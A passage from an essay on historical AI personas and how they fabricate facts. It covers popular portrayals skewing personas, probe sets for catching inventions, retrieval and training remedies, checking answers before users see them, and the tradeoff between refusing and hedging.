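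A persona can also get a well-known subject wrong in a way that raters like. Jacob Thomas, a data scientist, argued in a 2026 conference talk that personas of famous people tend to repeat popular portrayals of them. In *The Miranda Hypothesis* (2026), he named the idea after Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* made Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, a popular hero.

Thomas puts the Federalist Papers, the essays that Hamilton wrote with Madison and John Jay, at about 175,000 words. Reviews, lyrics, lesson plans and fan discussions of the musical Hamilton run to far more. A model learns from all of this text together, and nothing in its training automatically ranks a letter from 1789 above a recent post. Thomas concludes that the model will produce a composite Hamilton who is fluent and appealing but doesn't match the real man at any point in his life. Further training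 on people's preferences could make this worse, because the raters know Hamilton from the same musical.

If that is right, popularity lowers *q* for the falsehoods a persona is most likely to repeat. In the musical, Thomas Jefferson, Madison and Aaron Burr confront Hamilton about payments to the husband of his mistress. In fact, James Monroe, Frederick Muhlenberg and Abraham Venable confronted him, in 1792. A Hamilton persona that recalled the stage version would be describing an invented meeting, but a rater who had seen the show might count it as a sign of authenticity.

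Thomas's main example is a persona of Abraham Lincoln set in 1847. He asked it when a president may take the country to war without Congress. It defended the president's "inherent executive authority" and said that history had vindicated those who preserved the Union, although the Civil War was still 14 years away. In February 1848, Lincoln, then a congressman, wrote to his law partner William Herndon that the Constitution gave the war-making power to Congress so that no one man could bring the oppression of war on the people. The persona's answer sounds presidential, but it gives Lincoln a view he was arguing against at the time.

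These examples illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it. AI Engineer's *The Miranda Hypothesis* (2026), an article based on the talk, points out that comparing amounts of text doesn't show what any model's training data contained or how much each source influenced the model. The article also corrects one of Thomas's figures. He presented the 80.7% agreement reported for *InCharacter*, the interview-based personality test, as Hamilton's score, but it is an average over 32 characters.

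Thomas has designed a proper test with the historian Rick Halpern. The model answers the same five questions as Lincoln at each of four moments between 1847 and 1865. It does so once with Lincoln's own writings from the time, once with a modern biography and once with only the date, which makes 60 answers in all. A historian scores them, giving 40% of the marks for avoiding later ideas and vocabulary, 35% for consistency with the documents and 25% for what Lincoln could plausibly have known and cared about. There are no marks for sounding like Lincoln, because Thomas and Halpern thought they would reward the error the test is meant to find.

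They fixed the questions, scoring and predictions in advance. They expect the model to do worst when given only a date and best when given Lincoln's writings, and they expect the biography to produce answers that are more coherent than Lincoln was. Thomas told his audience that the experiment "has not been run at scale", and he presented no results. His hypothesis is plausible but unconfirmed. It fits what Klein's Obama bot did when it repeated other people's opinions of Obama.

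The planned test would also measure anachronism more directly than fabrication. A persona could avoid every idea from after its time and still invent a conversation that supposedly took place in 1847. The test's check against the documents might catch this, but only if the persona mentioned the conversation when answering one of five questions about principles.

### What conversation tests are good for

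Interaction tests arguably measure something people want. A museum visitor who finds an Eleanor of Castile persona dull may walk away, however accurate it is. Pupils may ask more questions when talking to a lively Gladstone persona than when reading a timeline. A conversation can also expose faults that a count of false claims would miss, such as an evasive answer, a tone unsuited to children or the Anne Frank bot's failure to mention the Nazis.

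This is a good reason to keep such tests, but not to treat a high score as evidence of accuracy. Users want accuracy too. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Respondents disagreed about whether a model should seem human at all. They were describing AI models in general, and someone who opens an app to joke with Napoleon may care less about the facts. But that person can't choose between fact and fiction if the conversation doesn't show which is which.

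Thomas solves this by giving no marks for voice. That suits an experiment on historical reasoning, but a museum needs to know about both voice and fabrication. If it reports them separately and sets a minimum standard for each, a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other, as it can in Bergman's average.

### Building a probe set

Inventions are easier to find with a probe set, a fixed list of questions chosen because a model is likely to invent an answer and a checker can tell if it does. These questions raise both *p* and *q* in the formula. If a persona invented something in half its answers and the checker caught 95% of the inventions, the persona would have only a 4% chance of answering five questions without being caught.

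A probe set for a Gladstone persona could contain four kinds of question.

| Kind | Example | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed record | "Which constituency did you represent in the summer of 1846?" | None | Any constituency |
| Impossible meeting | "What did Edmund Burke tell you about Ireland?" | Burke died before Gladstone was born | An account of the conversation |
| Sourced quotation | "Quote a line from your Home Rule speech of 8 April 1886 and say where it is printed." | Words found in a report of the speech, or an admission that he can't quote it exactly | Words or a source that don't exist |
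| Unanswerable | "What did you and your wife discuss at breakfast on 1 March 1869?" | He doesn't remember, or no record survives | A confident account |

The persona can give all the good answers while staying in character. A Gladstone persona could say that he was out of Parliament in the summer of 1846, or that he knew Burke only from reading him.

The impossible meetings work like those in HALoGEN. The set also needs harder cases, such as a dinner in London on a day when Gladstone's diary places him in Wales.

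Unanswerable questions need different scoring. If a Gladstone persona describes his breakfast on a particular morning, the checker can usually neither confirm nor refute the claims, so the checker instead counts how often the persona declines to answer. Someone also has to search Gladstone's diary and letters beforehand, in case he did write about that morning. Questions with a false premise, such as "What was your first speech as MP for Bristol about?", give a firmer result because the election returns prove that he never held that seat.

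A persona could pass all of these questions by denying everything. Each trap therefore needs a similar question that does have an answer, such as which constituency Gladstone represented in 1870 (Greenwich) or whether he ever met Darwin (he did, in 1877). A persona that denies meeting both Burke and Darwin hasn't shown that it can distinguish people Gladstone met from people he didn't.

The way the checker asks can change the result, so the set should include several versions of each question:

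- **With and without the premise.** "Did you ever meet Burke?" is easier to answer correctly than a request for Burke's advice. Asking both shows how readily the persona accepts a falsehood from the user.
- **In and out of character.** Putting the same questions to the same model without the persona would show whether playing Gladstone makes it invent more.
- **With a follow-up.** Asking "Where is that recorded?" can draw out further inventions, such as ChatGPT's made-up letter from Percy Ludgate.
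- **Within a longer conversation.** A list of 50 trick questions may put a model on its guard. Scattering them among ordinary ones is closer to how people would come across the problem.

The checker should report results for each kind of question separately, since an average could hide the fact that a persona handles dates well but makes up quotations. Even if the persona fabricated nothing on 50 independent questions of one kind, its true fabrication rate for that kind could still be as high as about 6%.

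To estimate how often the persona invents things in everyday use, a checker has to take a random sample of real conversations and check their claims. The probe results can differ greatly from that estimate because the questions are unusually hard. A persona might fail half of the probes but rarely invent anything for visitors who ask about Home Rule. It might also do well on the probes because its developer trained it on similar ones. Testers can make this less likely by keeping some questions unpublished and writing new ones for each round of testing.

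## What reduces fabrication and what it costs

Developers can use a probe set to find where a persona invents things. The remedy depends on whether the model lacks the facts, fails to detect that it lacks them, or has no check on its output. Developers of historical personas have mostly worked on the first problem, and few have counted inventions before and after their changes.

### Giving the persona documents

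The usual remedy is retrieval, which gives the model passages to answer from. DaCosta (2025), in *Speaking with the Past*, used it for a persona of Joseph Lister, the British surgeon who pioneered antiseptic surgery. DaCosta uploaded Lister's collected papers, a letter to Louis Pasteur, a biography and two later accounts to OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. The persona had instructions to speak like a Victorian gentleman scientist and avoid exaggeration. After several rounds of corrections, DaCosta asked it the same 14 questions in each of five sessions.

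Eleven questions were about Lister's life and work, and DaCosta had prepared the expected answers from the sources. The other three were about later medicine, and the persona handled them well. It said, "I must candidly confess that I am not aware of" penicillin. DaCosta also rated the tone and vocabulary highly, although the persona used Victorian greetings in only some answers.

DaCosta found only small faults. When asked for Lister's date of birth, the persona also described his parents. A few phrases suggested hindsight, such as "those minute organisms now known as microbes". That phrase may not be hindsight, because the word "microbe" dates from 1878, when Lister was in mid-career.

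DaCosta didn't measure fabrication. The person who built the persona was also its only judge, and no one counted fabrications claim by claim. The questions about penicillin tested the limits of Lister's knowledge, and the rest had documented answers, so none was likely to prompt an invented episode from Lister's life. An earlier version drifted out of character more often, but the new one used both more of Lister's writing and a newer model, so the improvement can't be credited to the added writing alone.

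The AI Theodore Roosevelt that went on show in North Dakota in July 2026 uses retrieval on a much larger scale. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft and the presidential library built it on a collection of about 300,000 records. The avatar searches a part of the collection that curators have reviewed, including Roosevelt's letters and speeches.

Visitors often ask about things that Roosevelt, who died in 1919, never heard of. The system answers by finding something similar from his own time:

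1. One model chooses a theme from the period, a story from a catalogue of 108 that curators prepared, and search terms for the archive. It also writes a short note on how the story relates to the question.
2. Software searches the archive and returns passages from letters and books.
3. A second model answers in Roosevelt's voice, using the story, the passages and the note.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about social media. The first model chose the theme of reaching the people directly and a story about how Roosevelt used speeches and the press. The search found passages on how he used the presidency as a "bully pulpit" (an excellent platform). The avatar said that in his day "the newspapers were my bully pulpit".

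According to the passages, the pulpit was the presidency. The reply may only be a loose metaphor, but it departs from its source even in an example the developers chose themselves. The rest of the reply is an opinion about how social media might serve a just cause, which no document could confirm. The method gives the avatar something relevant to say without modern references, but visitors can't tell from listening which parts come from the archive and which come from the model's reasoning.

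Nearly 5,000 visitors used the exhibit in its first two weeks. Wang and colleagues found that replies began an average of 2.8 seconds after the visitor finished, but they did not measure how faithful the replies were or how often they contained anachronisms. They say this would require comparing the replies with their sources. The library keeps transcripts and details of each search for up to 30 days, which could be used for this comparison, but research on individual conversations would first need an ethics review.

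Retrieval can also introduce errors from the documents. The library uses GPT-4.1 to transcribe scanned pages, and in a test on typed and handwritten records the model got about one word in ten wrong. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found that modern transcription models were more accurate than older software but tended to insert modern facts into old texts. A persona that accurately quoted one of these insertions would repeat text the transcription model had invented. Curators correct the Roosevelt transcriptions over time, but unreviewed ones go straight into the researchers' search index.

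A model can give a wrong answer even when it has an accurate source. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, gave a Polish school textbook to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Asked about central planning under Stalin, NotebookLM dated his move away from the New Economic Policy, which had allowed some private trade, to 1792 instead of 1927. The rest of the passage put events in a sensible order and read like a textbook.

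Werner calls this a "hinge-fact failure", because an otherwise sound account depends on one wrong fact. It is a distortion rather than an invention. Most readers would notice that 1792 can't be right, but they would be much less likely to notice 1925. The study covered five questions and four set-ups, two of which used the textbook, and Werner treats the error as an illustration rather than a basis for ranking the set-ups. The study can't show whether retrieval made errors more or less common.

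The choice of passages also matters. In Renze's memoir experiment, a crude keyword search still left 83% of scenes unconfirmed. In *InterviewSim*, the passages that made personas most lifelike differed slightly from those that produced the fewest contradictions.

### Training a persona to decline

Retrieval helps a model find a fact that is in the documents. Detecting that a fact is missing is a separate skill, and a model can be good at only one of the two. Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) measured both skills in *MusicTwins*. They trained Audio Flamingo Next, an open model that accepts text and sound, to answer questions about music as particular Reddit users would. These users mostly discussed classical music. Each persona had a written profile and a searchable memory of the user's posts.

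Some of the questions asked about experiences the person had never described. A typical one included a recording and asked when the person first heard the piece or whether they had performed it. The researchers used text matching to confirm that a composer or work did not appear in the person's posts. In harder cases, the person had mentioned the composer but not the piece, or the piece but not the detail in question. Other questions contained a false premise.

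A language model then wrote a short refusal to each question in the person's own style. In one example, an imaginary amateur pianist took up the instrument again at 35. Asked what about Liszt's "La campanella" brought her back, she confirms her age at the time, which is documented, but adds, "I can't pin it on this piece, I'm afraid." She declines only the part of the question that has no source.

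The final test used ten people whose posts had played no part in training.

| Measure, out of 100 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts available in memory | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Undocumented experiences correctly declined | 40.0 | 58.0 |
| Similarity to the person's writing style | 77.9 | 80.5 |

Before training, the model already had the profile and the memory and was good at retrieving facts, but it handled only 20 of the 50 questions about undocumented experiences correctly. Training raised that to 29 and barely changed its score on documented facts. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from −4 to +40 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

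The model still failed 21 of the 50 questions. Some of these failures may have been evasive replies rather than inventions, because the judge marked both wrong. The judge also accepted "As an AI I have no personal experiences" as a correct refusal, and the style score excluded refusals. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model refused in the persona's voice, although it was trained on refusals written that way.

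Results from an earlier stage of training suggest that teaching a model to decline can make it worse at reacting in character. Liessens Dujardin and Miao first trained the model to use evidence and to decline when there was none. On a separate set of questions about four people, correct refusals rose from 36% to 86%. But the score for questions that asked for a new reaction to a recording, in keeping with the person's tastes, fell from 42 to 29. When the researchers added examples of such reactions, that score recovered to 41, but the model became somewhat worse at declining.

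In the last stage, a judge rewarded both good answers and correct refusals. Refusals then reached 93%, and fresh reactions reached 50%. This balance is encouraging, but the refusal figures probably come from only 28 questions, and the result was much lower in the final test on ten other people.

### Training on Madison's own texts

A developer can also try to put more of the facts into the model. The Madison persona that made up diary entries did worst on questions about what Madison had written, so Bergman prepared new training examples from Madison's writings.

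Bergman matched the ten weakest test questions with relevant sources, such as Madison's 1791 speech on the national bank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used these passages to write sample answers that included Madison's phrases, and an untrained copy of Qwen 3 answered the same questions in its ordinary style. Training then made answers like Claude's more probable and answers like Qwen's less probable. Bergman added 225 new pairs of answers to the existing 1,273. Of the new pairs, 35 targeted the weakest questions and 60 drew on Madison's letters for his private voice.

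The average score for questions about Madison's documented positions and words rose from 7.80 to 8.53 out of ten. Changing the base model and the training settings had not affected it. Scores in every other category, including private voice and staying in character, changed by at most 0.15, so the gain in accuracy apparently did not weaken the persona.

Part of the gain may have come from practice, however, because Bergman built some of the new examples around the test questions. The category has only eight questions, and its score includes marks for voice. The evaluation did not count invented details, so an answer with a made-up letter could still have scored fairly high. New questions about other documents, with a separate count of inventions, would be a better test.

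The training answers could also have contained factual errors. Bergman's automatic filter checked only for faults of style (contractions, bullet points and modern phrases), so it would have passed a fluent sentence that credited Madison with a letter he never wrote.

### Training only on old texts

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their training answers much more strictly. They trained a model called TypewriterLM from scratch on English texts from 1700 to 1913, mostly books from Harvard's library. To teach it to answer questions, they used answers built from passages in those texts. A program accepted an answer only if

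words in the answer ⊆ *V*(*p*) ∪ *A*

*V*(*p*) is the set of words in the source passage *p*, and *A* is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Every number in the answer also had to appear in the passage. The program allowed for some differences in word endings and some scanning errors, and discarded every answer that still failed.

The rule was mainly meant to keep modern language out, but it also excludes any name or date that isn't in the passage. It can't exclude a false statement that rearranges the passage's words. If a passage says that Gladstone succeeded Disraeli as Chancellor in 1852, the rule would also accept "Disraeli succeeded Gladstone as Chancellor in 1852". The rule applies only to training examples, so after training TypewriterLM can write any name or number.

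Luo and colleagues tested how well several period models recalled events from before their cut-off dates. They described each event without its date and asked the model whether it knew of the event and could explain and date it. For the strict score, a model had to give the right year and at least one correct detail that wasn't in the question. The looser score required only the detail.

| Model | Texts up to | Parameters | Strict | Looser |
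|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 training answers | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 20.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 training answers | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 13.5% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Each model was tested only on events before its own cut-off, so Talkie-1930 had 719 questions and TypewriterLM had 576. Talkie-1930 was clearly the best, but it is also the largest of these models. On the strict score, GPT-1900 and the better version of TypewriterLM are too close to separate. GPT-1900 learned to converse from answers that modern models wrote without the word-matching rule, so the comparison gives no sign that the rule improved recall. Training a version of TypewriterLM without the rule would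 have been a fairer test, but Luo and colleagues did not do this.

These scores don't measure fabrication. A model could fail a question by saying it didn't know, by giving the wrong year or by making up a battle. An answer could also pass under the looser score with one correct detail and several invented ones.

The same test included events after each model's cut-off, 1,168 of them for TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues used these to check whether modern knowledge had leaked into the training texts, and no model showed such knowledge in more than 0.9% of its answers. They did not report how many of the other answers were refusals and how many were confident inventions. Counting the refusals and inventions separately would give a useful measure of fabrication, since a model without leaked knowledge can only guess at the details of these events.

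Training a model only on old texts does not prevent fabrication. Facts that appear once or never in the training data are probably a bigger problem for such a model than for a modern one, because it has less text to learn from.

Some leaked answers contain real information from after the model's cut-off but get the particulars wrong. Asked about the New Deal, an earlier run of Talkie-1930 gave the correct year, 1933, but attributed its start to Congress setting up a "national economic council". Congress passed no such law. TypewriterLM gave 27 November 1918 as the date Czechoslovakia became a republic. The volume that Luo and colleagues think was the source gives 18 October, and the proclamation in Prague was on 28 October.

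The method also reduces general ability. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with four options per question, TypewriterLM scored 36%, compared with 66% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Some of this gap comes from the language of the test. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in older prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40% and Qwen3-4B fell to 54%.

A period voice isn't guaranteed either. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge Talkie-1930's replies and to hold practice conversations with it. They say this inevitably gave it some modern habits, and a smaller version answered in lists after this training.

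### Checking an answer before anyone sees it

None of these methods stops a particular false claim from reaching the user. For that, software has to check the draft answer first. It can do so in three steps:

1. A program or a second model picks out the quotations, offices, seats, meetings and dates in the draft.
2. The program looks for each quotation in a collection of the person's own words, and for each office or seat in a complete list. It compares the date of each meeting with the lives of the people involved.
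3. If a record contradicts a claim, the software removes it or asks the model to try again. If there is no record either way, the persona can leave the claim out or present it as a guess.

A Gladstone persona that claimed to have sat for Bristol would fail at the second step. NotebookLM's statement about Stalin would fail too, since he was not born until 1878, but only if the program compared the date in the statement, 1792, with his birth year. If it only checked whether 1792 appeared somewhere in the textbook, the error could easily pass, because a history of Europe is likely to mention that year in discussing the French Revolution.

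Exact matching works well for quotations when the collection is complete and accurate. The collection should contain the speaker's own works rather than web pages, because many web pages wrongly credit Voltaire with the line about defending to the death the right to speak. Transcription errors are a bigger practical problem. If one word in ten is wrong and the errors are spread evenly, only about 35% of ten-word quotations (0.9¹⁰) will contain no errors. Errors in the Roosevelt records are concentrated in handwriting, so quotations from typed letters should match much more often, but a checker that required a perfect match would still reject many real quotations. It could instead accept near matches and show the user the scanned page.

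These checks miss most claims about private life, so a model judge or a person must check those. Automatically blocking everything a judge flags can remove more sound claims than false ones, as it would in the earlier example, where most of the flagged claims were false alarms.

A model reviews what the Roosevelt exhibit's avatar says, but by default it only observes. The designers didn't want safety checks to make the avatar pause, and an early filter had ended a conversation because it matched "kill" in the harmless phrase "killer view". The review runs while the avatar is speaking, so visitors would hear about an invented meeting even if the model detected it. The system converts text to speech a sentence at a time, so a quick lookup of names and dates before each sentence might be practical, though Wang and colleagues don't report trying one.

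### Refusing too often

How cautious a persona should be depends on the harm an invention would do. Suppose a correct detail is worth 1, an invented one costs *c*, and leaving the detail out is worth nothing. If the detail has a probability *p* of being right, including it is worthwhile when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

How likely a detail should be to be correct before the persona states it depends on *c*, the harm of an invented detail divided by the benefit of a correct one. If *c* is 1, the persona should state any detail that is more likely right than wrong. If *c* is 9, the detail should be at least 90% likely to be right. For an accusation of a crime, a developer might reasonably set *c* at 99 or higher, which requires a likelihood of at least 99%.

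A strict threshold can withhold many true details. If 100 details each have an 80% chance of being right, a persona with a 90% threshold would withhold all of them, losing about 80 true details to avoid about 20 false ones. That may be acceptable in a school but too strict for a game. The calculation also assumes that the model can estimate *p*, and models' own reports of what they know are unreliable. Developers would have to set the threshold by testing the persona on questions with known answers, including enough answerable ones to measure how much true information it withholds.

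### Marking conjecture

A persona can sometimes hedge instead of stating a detail or refusing to answer. Asked about dinner on an evening with no surviving record, Gladstone could say, "I often dined with colleagues, and may have done so that night, but I cannot tell you who was there." The visitor learns something true about his habits and can tell which part is a guess. Hedging need not spoil the voice, since real speakers do it too, as the *Question Time* panellists did.

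The Roosevelt exhibit has a notice that an AI generates the responses. Like Character.AI's old warning that everything was made up, it applies equally to documented facts and guesses. Marking the difference within each answer would be more useful. The captions that already appear as the avatar speaks could use one symbol for sourced statements and another for inferences from Roosevelt's views. A voice-only persona would need to say which is which.

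Marking too many claims as uncertain makes a persona tedious, and users may stop noticing the qualifications. A model could also learn to put "perhaps" in front of anything it hasn't checked. A false claim such as "I sat for Bristol" is still false with "perhaps" in front of it, so the model should check each claim first and mark only those that the records leave open.
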